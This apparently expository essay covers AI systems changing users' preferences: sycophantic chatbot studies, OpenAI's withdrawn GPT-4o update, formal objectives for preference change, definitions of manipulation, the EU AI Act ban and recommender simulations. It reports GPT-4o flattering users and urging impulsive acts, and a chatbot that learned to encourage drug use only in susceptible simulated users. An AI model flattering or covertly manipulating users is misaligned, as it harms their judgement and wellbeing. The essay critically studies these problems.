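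In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured guilt and repair instead, but this result is a reason to suspect that they found a larger effect because they used a disapproving chatbot for comparison.

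The evidence that services have an incentive to flatter users is stronger. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar difference in approval, with participants rating an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. Conversations were about equally long, averaging 3.57 and 3.28 exchanges. In that study, flattery would therefore have helped a service that optimised for approval but not one that optimised for the number of messages.

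### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it relied on user approval. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

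The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but they have not been shown to be its only cause.

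OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. Its tests with a small number of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

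The incident is evidence that an incentive from user approval can affect a widely used product. It is weaker evidence of a learned strategy, since OpenAI reports a general increase in agreeableness and no targeting of susceptible users. OpenAI also gives no measurements of how users' judgement or preferences changed, and the update was fully available for only a few days.

### Small effects, large audiences

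Measured effects on ordinary users are mostly small. Social satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations lower in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect. The two large Facebook experiments found no significant change in attitudes. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (not the feeding robot team). The assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but lonely people may also seek out chatbots more.

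Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects can matter across hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in 2025. The argument is most convincing for people already close to serious trouble. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve in a population of 100 million, and 2.3 million people fall below a level at which they need help. If everyone's satisfaction drops by 0.2 standard deviations, that number rises to about 3.6 million. This calculation assumes that everyone uses a sycophantic chatbot and that it affects them all equally. It also leaves out benefits, which scale in the same way.

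Whether effects grow with time depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a chatbot changes an attitude by 0.1 points each week. If half of the accumulated change fades every week, the total is about 0.18 points after three weeks and never exceeds 0.2. If only a tenth fades, the total is 0.27 after three weeks and approaches 1. The two cases would be hard to distinguish in a short study, but a survey one week after people stopped using the chatbot would measure 0.09 points in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

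The existing results are mixed on whether chatbots' effects on users level off or keep growing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted, which suggests a plateau. But people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it did not remember earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots that do remember could have a stronger effect, but the study did not test this.

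Experiments that change individual people's feeds or chatbots also miss effects that spread between people. If a feed changes one person's opinion and that person persuades a friend in the comparison group, the measured difference shrinks even though the total effect has grown. Sprenger and colleagues' model includes this spread, but only in simulation. To measure it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with communities whose feeds stayed the same.

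## Which changes to a user are acceptable

A ban on all influence would rule out teaching, therapy and exercise programmes, which people use because they want to change. Designers therefore need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

It is hard to say whether a change is acceptable when the user's evaluations before and after it conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every evaluation the user could come to hold. Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense because he opposes conspiracy content until it converts him. The designer then has to decide which evaluations count, and does so by choosing the system's objective.

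Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. In the formulas below, r_θ(t) is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), the value that a user in evaluative state θ gives to step t. All sums run over the horizon H, and the system maximises their expected value.

### The man who wants to be a poet

One of the test cases comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

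In the paper, the unhappy poet scores each step of his new life at −10. To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose the ambitious Derek scores a step as a poet at 10, and both score a step of ordinary life at 0. Encouragement makes Derek a poet from the next step on, but a step without encouragement returns him to ordinary life and his old ambition.

If the assistant encourages Derek for three steps, he spends one step in ordinary life and two as a poet. The ambitious Derek would give these three steps a total score of 20, while the poet Derek would give them −20. Both would give three steps of ordinary life a total score of 0.

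### Scoring by the user's evaluation at some moment

**Initial reward** uses the evaluation the user starts with:

Σ r_θ0(t)

This approach never counts changed preferences, so that the system has no reason to change them. It works for Bob if the system meets him before his conversion. It fails for Derek because the assistant earns a reward of 20 by turning him into a poet and keeping him one, even though he now hates it.

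Optimizing for initial reward can also lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the designer records his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, and will convert him again if he loses interest on his own. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

**Real-time reward**, the objective behind the basic argument for influence, uses the evaluation the user has at each step:

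Σ r_θt(t)

Under this criterion, the user judges each moment by the preferences they have at the time. This protects Derek, because living as a poet would lose 10 points per step, but it doesn't protect Bob.

In a cooking game in the paper's appendix, these two objectives can push a person in opposite directions. A robot and a human player make soup together. The player enjoys only serving at first, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions can get more enjoyment from each soup. A robot optimizing real-time reward does better by blocking the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions. A robot optimizing initial reward does better by stopping the player from putting even one onion in the pot, in case their taste changes.

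**Final reward** uses the evaluation the user has at the end:

Σ r_θH(t)

The reason for scoring the whole experience by the user's final preferences is that people often judge best in retrospect. But this ignores the user's earlier objections, so converting Bob is worthwhile for the system even when it plans only one step ahead. For Derek, the best three-step plan is to encourage him twice and then stop. He is unhappy for two steps, then returns to his old ambition in time to score the whole experience at 20.

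Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Training can then reward a chatbot for anything that makes readers prefer its answer, including flattery and leaving out information.

**Myopic reward** uses the current evaluation but scores only the present step:

r_θt(t)

A myopic system, which considers only the current step, will not plan to change the user for later reward. It can still choose clickbait, which brings immediate reward. With the numbers above, it also has no reason to avoid encouraging Derek, because his misery begins only in the next step. A myopic tutor would also be of limited use, because it would never set a dull exercise to help a student progress over the next month.

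### Scoring against the no-action baseline

**Natural shifts reward** uses the evaluations the user would have had without the system, weighted by their probability:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · r_θ(t)

Suppose a football fan would have a 30 per cent chance of losing interest by next year without the system's influence. If a fan scores a match at 10 and someone who has lost interest scores it at 0, the system scores next year's match at 7. Unlike initial reward, this method allows for how people change by themselves.

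This objective, however, assigns no value to improvements that only the system could bring about. If a pupil would never have come to enjoy algebra without the system, the system scores every lesson as a bored pupil would. The objective doesn't prevent harmful influence either. Derek would remain ambitious without the assistant's influence, so the assistant again earns 20 by making him a poet.

**Constrained real-time reward** adds a condition to the real-time objective:

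maximise Σ r_θt(t), subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

One rule requires the user's evaluations to develop exactly as they would have without the system. Within that limit, the system may serve the user as well as it can. The rule protects both Bob and Derek, but it also forbids the tutor, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

### One privileged evaluation, or agreement among all

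**Privileged reward** uses a single evaluation θ* that the designer considers correct:

Σ r_θ*(t)

The privileged evaluation may be one the user never has. Carroll and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. But nobody can ask such a person, so someone has to decide what they would say.

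Even when θ* is well chosen, a system that privileges it can gain by changing the user's preferences to something else. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. A system that privileges this original preference gains by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. He then drinks two units, as he originally wanted, but he scores his days at −5 instead of −1 because he worries and still misses his target.

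The last objective, **ParetoUD**, requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that no evaluation prefers doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score under evaluation θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy scores higher under one evaluation without scoring lower under another. Suppose a pupil would score a course at 2 before taking it and 8 afterwards, and would score having no course at 0 both times. The course passes because it scores higher than no course both times. If the pupil's score beforehand were −1, the course would fail, however much they valued it later.

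The test permits beneficial influence without requiring a list of legitimate methods, but it is so cautious that for Bob and Derek, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

Unanimity also doesn't guarantee that a change is good for the person who changes. Frightening the man into drinking more water passes the test. Before the scare, he prefers drinking two units to one, and once anxious, he would also rather miss his target by one unit than by two. Each evaluation compares the two amounts of water at one fixed level of worry, so none of them counts the added worry. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess.

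The table shows the best policies they report for Bob before his conversion, for Derek, and for a news reader whom clickbait would disillusion. In their version of the news example, the reader still prefers news to clickbait after becoming disillusioned.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Do nothing | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Real-time | Convert | Do nothing | News, with clickbait in the last step |
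| Final | Convert | Encourage, then stop | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | May encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcomes in all three cases, but only by choosing the default action. They would also choose the default where a change might be welcome.

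### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

The drawback of this caution is clear in the case of Diana, the tired user of the fitness program. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the program to nudge her and the recommender to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues use this to argue against any universal formula. Suppose a system starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. An objective that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat the two situations alike, so if they should be treated differently, it will handle one of them wrongly.

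One objection is that the description is incomplete, and that a good designer would add whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on the description being incomplete, but doubt that designers can learn everything relevant from people and express it as scores. The argument therefore shows that designers need more information than the scores contain, but it doesn't show that there is no right answer. It also depends on an intuition that not everyone shares. Diana may just want to be left in peace, and Carroll and colleagues worry that nudging her would be paternalistic.

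Consent is one piece of missing information. Suppose Diana installed the program to get fitter and chose how often it may nudge her, while Bob only wanted something to watch. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the bans in the EU's AI Act, also take consent into account. In one example, a system uses subliminal techniques to teach a language. The Commission does not consider it manipulative if it operates openly and the user freely agrees to it.

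A user's earlier consent can conflict with a later request. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Whether the assistant orders the burger or refuses, it overrides one of her requests. A designer could reduce the conflict by agreeing with Alice in advance on how she can cancel the rule, for instance after a day's wait.

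The reasons for a change also matter. A program can tell Diana why exercise might give her more energy, and she can find out whether it does. If Bob changes his mind only because he has seen the same claims a hundred times, he hasn't had a comparable chance to test them. The Commission similarly says that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people accurate information and helps them evaluate it. But accurate information can still mislead, for example if a program tells someone with a heart condition only about the benefits of exercise.

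Whether a change is reversible doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. In the formal model, both Bob and Diana return to their original state as soon as the system stops. But the converted Bob doesn't want it to stop, so an off switch does little to protect him. Regular breaks from the content would give him more chance to reconsider. Permanent changes can also be acceptable, since few people would object to learning to read because they can't unlearn it.

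Users can endorse a change before it happens, afterwards or both. Later endorsement is weak evidence by itself that a change was acceptable, because the influence may have produced the endorsement. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which the experimenters secretly altered the record of participants' stated views. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. Ashton and Franklin say it becomes impossible to know whether a system serves its users well or has changed them until they are easy to serve.

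If users endorse a change beforehand, their approval is not a result of the change, though the system may already have influenced them in other ways. But people cannot always judge in advance what they have not experienced. A child may see no point in music lessons and be grateful for them at twenty. For adults who can understand what a program will do, agreement beforehand is better evidence than approval afterward. For children, someone else has to judge, and the child's later gratitude is not enough evidence on its own.

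### Preferences about one's own preferences

Parfit used the poet to ask whether a desire still matters after it has gone. Someone who wanted ice cream as a child has no reason to eat it now if they no longer like it. But some desires are not conditional on the person continuing to have them. A young man may want to be a poet whatever he comes to want later. Similarly, the original Bob wants never to see conspiracy content, even if he comes to enjoy it. An objective that uses only current desires gives these wishes no weight, while initial reward considers nothing else, even when this makes Derek miserable. Carroll and colleagues think Parfit's work and their own results suggest that there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change.

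One proposal is to ask people which preferences they want to have. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues call the second desire a meta-preference. They acknowledge that their model can include meta-preferences only indirectly, because each score applies to a step, not to a change from one evaluative state to another. They suggest letting users score those changes too. This could separate two cases that the original scores could not. When tired, Diana may dislike a nudge but want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist.

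The proposal depends on how a system uses the answers. Suppose the original Bob gives his own conversion an extra penalty of 1,000 points, and the system adds this to his real-time reward. Over 13 steps, converting him now earns 100 points and doing nothing earns 130. Over 14 steps, converting him earns 200 and doing nothing earns 140. The penalty only delays the point at which converting him earns more than doing nothing, from the third step to the fourteenth.

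A veto would protect Bob at any horizon, but it would also let a person's present preferences block every later change of mind. The lock-in problem would then recur in the choice of which changes to allow. For example, someone raised to despise other religions might veto the change that would benefit them most.

Meta-preferences can also change under influence. Once converted, Bob may be glad that he has finally seen the truth, so the system has to ask him before it starts to influence him. People may also have no settled view. Derek might want to keep his love of poetry, or he might prefer to lose it if he knew how it would end. Asking people about their meta-preferences is useful, especially when they hold them firmly and the system has not yet acted, but someone still has to decide which answers count.

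### A definition of manipulation

A designer can examine how the system causes a change instead of comparing a user's evaluations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not require every definition to include all four.

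A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Such incentives can lead to manipulation, but a language model trained on internet text can also copy manipulative writing, so designers have to examine the training data as well as the objective.

*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. A system intends a behaviour, in this sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition says nothing about consciousness, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible. They discuss several ways to make intent testable:

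- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that the system took the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to score better.
- Ashton requires that the system had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it.
- Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, which suggests changing those effects and watching whether the system maintains its influence.

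*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people what they noticed, but they may not understand the system, and asking about influence may lead them to say they noticed it.

By one definition, an action *harms* someone if they would have been better off without it. This leaves open whether manipulation must be harmful. For example, making registration the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, partly because people rarely bother to change a default. The result may be good, but it doesn't come from people thinking about organ donation.

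Other definitions give covertness a larger role. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor's product, but it would not cover an addictive game whose players know what it is doing and still cannot stop. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire.

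### Testing the definition on a robot and a chatbot

The feeding robot asks easy questions and never uses the answers, which is a borderline case. It has a clear incentive to ask, because a question moves the user's modelled engagement towards the target and so improves the controller's score. But the user chose that target, so the incentive is to bring about a state the user asked for.

The tests of intent give different results for the controller. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions, it intends to ask the question, because it compares asking with staying silent and picks the option with the better predicted score. Under Ashton's conditions, it does not intend to engage the user, because it has no sensor for engagement and cannot observe whether the question worked. The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what the experimenter changes. The controller would choose differently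 if someone edited the engagement equation, but not if real users stopped finding the questions engaging.

The question is partly covert, since users see it but may mistake its purpose. An experimenter could check this by asking them after the meal what they thought their answers were for. The harm appears small because participants rated the robot well, although they may have been partly mistaken in feeling more in control.

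The questions are probably not manipulative if manipulation requires harm, but they may be if covert influence on someone's attention is enough. Explaining the questions openly would avoid the dispute. People might then engage with them less, which would suggest that their engagement had depended partly on the false belief.

A clearer case is the chatbot of Williams and colleagues, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the simulated users who rewarded it. It had an incentive to do this because training rewarded it for user approval. It treated different users differently, which is good evidence of a systematic pattern, although no one looked inside it for a plan. A real user would not know that the chatbot warned other people against the same drug, and encouraging drug use is plainly harmful. The example meets all four conditions, though the users were simulated.

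A therapy chatbot that openly teaches breathing exercises for anxiety can have the same kind of incentive and intent as a manipulative one. Its designers may train it to reduce anxiety, and it may choose each exercise for that effect. Incentive and intent help an investigator find the source of an influence, but covertness and harm better distinguish manipulation from therapy.

### The prohibition in EU law

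Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some forms of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission lists four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
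3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

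| Element | Carroll, Chan and colleagues | Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A behaviour increases reward in training | Not a separate condition |
| Intent | The system acts as if it plans for the effect | No human intent needed |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system tries to change them | Common, but not always needed |
| Harm | The person would have been better off otherwise | Must be significant |

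*Strengthening the EU AI Act* connects the word "purposefully" with intent in the planning sense, rather than with the company's intent to manipulate. This reading excludes behaviour that is manipulative only by chance. The Commission later took a similar view. Citing Carroll, Chan and colleagues, it explains that the ban can apply even if a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending this. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where serious harm is likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says that no intention to manipulate is needed, and adds that complying with data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms can help a company show that it complies with the ban.

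The ban can also apply when people know about the influence but cannot resist it, so it can cover some cases that a definition based on hidden influence excludes. It could cover the addictive game if the harm were serious enough.

The law is much narrower than everyday ideas of manipulation because it requires harm. The Commission finds that a therapy chatbot using subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would be unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A well-being chatbot would fall under the ban, even if its provider meant well, if it exploited users' vulnerabilities to push them into extreme exercise without rest or water and serious injury was foreseeable. In simulation, Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged drug use in susceptible users, which would resemble the second case if the system were on the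 market.

The feeding robot's questions would almost certainly remain legal. They might mislead users, but nothing suggests they cause significant harm. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but it does not require the system to impair an informed decision. That difference matters for a robot intended for people with disabilities. The Commission names assistive robots among the systems that can benefit such users. As an example of what the ban could cover, it describes a robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health.

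Neither ban is well suited to gradual preference shifts. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, its cumulative effects, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Lasting harm usually counts as significant, but a change in preferences is not harm merely because it lasts. A video service that slowly narrowed a user's interests to politics might never cause any one decision that a regulator could call distorted.

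The Commission also says that effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A chatbot that made hundreds of millions of people slightly less satisfied with their friends might do great harm in total and still fall outside the ban, because the effect on each user would be too small.

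## Predicting effects on users before deployment

The EU ban covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has already happened, so a provider has reason to estimate a system's effects on users before releasing it. The provider's existing logs are of limited help. Suppose a video service has always mixed its topics and is now considering showing political videos in blocks of 20. The logs record how people responded to the mixture, but the service needs to know what they would want after a block. Many recommenders cannot represent a change in what a user wants. Matrix factorisation, one of the most popular methods, fills in a table with one rating for each user and item. As Lankireddy and colleagues point out, this assumes that the ratings never change.

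### Predictions that change their own outcome

A prediction is performative when making it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic and recommender systems as examples. If a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers another way, the jam may never form. If a service predicts that someone will click on politics and therefore shows them more of it, the prediction makes those clicks more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a predictive model as a causal intervention, so data from before the release may be a poor guide to what happens after it.

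*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which engineers optimise a model and deploy it, which changes the data. In an invented example, a service predicts that a share p of a user's clicks will go to politics and chooses its videos accordingly, which makes the actual share 0.1 + 0.8p. A prediction of 30 per cent produces an actual share of 34 per cent. The engineers retrain on the new data and predict 34 per cent, which produces about 37 per cent. With further retraining, the predicted and actual shares rise towards 50 per cent, where the prediction is right because the service has moved the user's clicks there.

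The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasts were invalid because they can change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* recounts that three later scholars argued in reply that some prediction will equal the outcome it causes if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, but that such predictions are not always desirable. A recommender's accuracy after release is therefore no evidence that it has left its users unchanged.

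### From logged choices to preference shifts

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts in recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate the effect of a new policy before anyone uses it. The method has four steps:

1. Infer users' preferences from their past choices.
2. Learn how those preferences change with what users see.
3. Simulate the same users under the new policy.
4. Compare the predicted preferences with shifts that the designer assumes to be safe.

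For step 1, Carroll and colleagues use the noisily rational choice model again. The reward of item x is now u·x, where u represents the user's preferences, and β replaces θ as the measure of how consistently the user picks the better item:

P(x) = exp(β · u·x) / Σ exp(β · u·y)

If β is 2, a user who values a cooking video at 0.8 and a political video at 0.2 picks the cooking video 77 per cent of the time. A designer who knows β can work backwards from the 77 per cent to the difference of 0.6 between the two values.

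For step 2, a neural network takes the items a user has seen and chosen so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses this distribution to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network to make the choices in the logs more likely. Training does not require knowing users' actual preferences. Earlier simulations of preference shifts assumed that the researcher already knew how preferences change.

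In step 3, the new policy picks a list of items, and the program draws the simulated user's choice from the network's predicted probabilities and adds both to the user's history for the next round. The average over many runs is the forecast. Because the old policy may already have influenced the users, the team also trained a version that estimates their initial preferences from later choices and replays their history under a different policy. Its estimates were generally somewhat less accurate.

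Step 4 uses the formula

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user chooses at step t under the new policy, u_t represents the user's preferences under that policy, and u_t^safe represents the preferences after a safe shift. In the two-item example, suppose the new policy would bring the user to value politics at 0.7 and cooking at 0.3, while a safe shift would lead to 0.4 and 0.6. If the policy shows only the political video, the step adds 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to the distance. If it shows both, the user picks politics 69 per cent of the time, and the step adds only about 0.11 on average, because each choice of cooking subtracts 0.3.

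D measures how much more the changed user values their choices than they would have after a safe shift. It can therefore miss a change in the user's taste for things the policy doesn't show them. For example, if the policy showed only politics and destroyed the user's interest in cooking, but left the value they place on politics at 0.4, D would be zero.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change from the initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random. They claim only that a large distance from these shifts should prompt a closer look, not that every other change is bad. A designer can also subtract the two distances from engagement during training to penalise a recommender for moving users away from the safe shifts.

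### Results with synthetic users

The team tested the method on synthetic users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, which drifted towards whatever would make the expected recommendations more enjoyable. The team also made users choose more consistently when their preferences were in certain parts of the circle. A recommender could get more engagement from consistent users, so it had an incentive to shift users' preferences towards those parts.

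The table shows average totals for three recommenders, each trained directly on the synthetic users. The columns differ in the preferences used to value the same choices.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

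The unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35 per cent lower in total than the myopic one, which scored 40 per cent lower than the penalised one. The penalised recommender's lead is unsurprising, since the team trained it on those three measures with equal weight. Comparing the other two is more informative because neither was trained to maximise the total. The unpenalised recommender planned ahead and got more engagement than the myopic one, but it made choices that users would have disliked if their preferences had shifted naturally or not at all. A myopic recommender trained with the penalty scored 12.90, so the penalty worked better in a recommender that planned ahead.

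These percentages don't measure how often real recommenders shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive, and expect real users to have more complex dynamics.

The learned user model predicted the synthetic users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. The team then gave the method a choice model with the wrong values of β. The estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when the error was moderate, but got worse when it was larger. The error also made the model worse at predicting choices it had not seen in training. A real service can observe such choices, so it could use this check to compare candidate choice models.

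### Preferences, habits and missing data

That check cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. Suppose a user who picked cooking 77 per cent of the time now picks it 92 per cent of the time. The difference in value may have doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, which is a preference shift. Or β may have doubled from 2 to 4, in which case the user wants the same things but chooses more carefully. Both explanations fit the data exactly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different estimates of preferences can imply identical choices. In their simulation, assuming a mathematical form for the estimates was enough to recover good ones, but real users may not fit that form.

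Habits cause a similar problem. If someone always clicks the top item and a new policy puts politics at the top, a choice model that ignores position will infer a new interest in politics. The designer can test for this by shuffling the order on a small share of visits, since habitual clicks would stay at the top position instead of following the political items. Simulators can also mix up habit and preference. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that give each user a set of preferences and a separate level of activity, which should affect only how long the user browses. As the title indicates, the activity level also affects the preferences.

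A new policy can also produce histories unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs come from many different policies, which would make such gaps smaller. In their main test of a new policy, the network accurately predicted how preferences would shift under the random recommender. But half of the training histories came from a policy that made the random recommender's selection 80 per cent of the time, so the network had to extrapolate very little. The video service with no record of 20 political videos in a row would have to extrapolate much further. It could at least flag simulated histories that have no close match in its logs and treat the forecasts for them as guesses.

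The random recommender may be a poor stand-in for the no-action baseline, whether or not that baseline is morally appropriate. Carroll and colleagues would ideally measure how preferences develop in a person who can see and consider all the available content. They used random lists as an approximation because these remove the recommender's own choices. But a person with no recommender might do other things, such as search for videos or ask friends, whereas the synthetic users had to pick an item every time. Someone might value politics at 0.1 without the service, 0.4 after months of random videos, and 0.7 under a new policy. The measured shift would then be 0.3, although the service had caused a shift of 0.6.

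### Grading a controller with its own user model

A real service would also have to use its learned user model to train the recommender and to estimate the shifts. Carroll and colleagues tested both uses. The table compares each recommender's true total with the learned model's estimate.

| Objective | Trained on | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | Synthetic users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
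| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Synthetic users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly put both penalised recommenders far ahead of the unpenalised ones, the result that matters most for choosing between them. But the estimate for the worst recommender was the most inflated, at more than twice its true total. The learned model predicted that this recommender's users would still get some value from their choices after a natural shift (1.48), when the true value was −1.83.

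Training a recommender on the learned user model made the model's estimate of its effects more favourable relative to the truth under both objectives. With the penalised objective, the recommender trained on the model scored higher under that model than the one trained on the synthetic users, although its true score was lower. Training favours actions that score well under the model, including some that do so only because the model is wrong about them. If the same model is then used to evaluate the recommender, those errors inflate its score.

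The feeding robot's simulation scores were circular for the same reason. One precaution is to test a controller with a user model that wasn't used to train it, preferably one built from different data and assumptions. Two user models that share a mistaken model of how users choose could still give the same wrong answer.

### Language models as simulated users

Researchers increasingly use a language model to simulate the user instead of writing equations for the user's preferences. The model can simulate a choice from just a description of a person and a list of items, even for a policy that no one has tried.

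Some early results were encouraging. *SimUSER* (2025) used simulated users to choose a recommender's settings and reported that engagement and satisfaction improved on the live service. Settings chosen with a standard offline accuracy measure did no better than the original system. *AlignUSER* (2026) compared simulated engagement with results from 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, in which different users had received different recommendation strategies. Its simulator predicted the real outcomes better than the alternatives, including SimUSER. Both comparisons used the developers' proprietary data, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

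A simulator can rank policies well and still misjudge the size of their effects. *UserArena* (2026) ran eight simulators, each with 10,000 simulated users, on two ways of ranking products already compared in a real A/B test. All eight correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rate. The closest reproduced 71 per cent of the real effect and AlignUSER only 2 per cent, while two versions of GPT-6 overstated it, at 158 and 215 per cent. This was a single A/B test, but designers need to know the size of a shift to judge whether it is large enough to worry about. Predictions about preferences are also harder to check than predictions about clicks, because logs don't record users' actual preferences.

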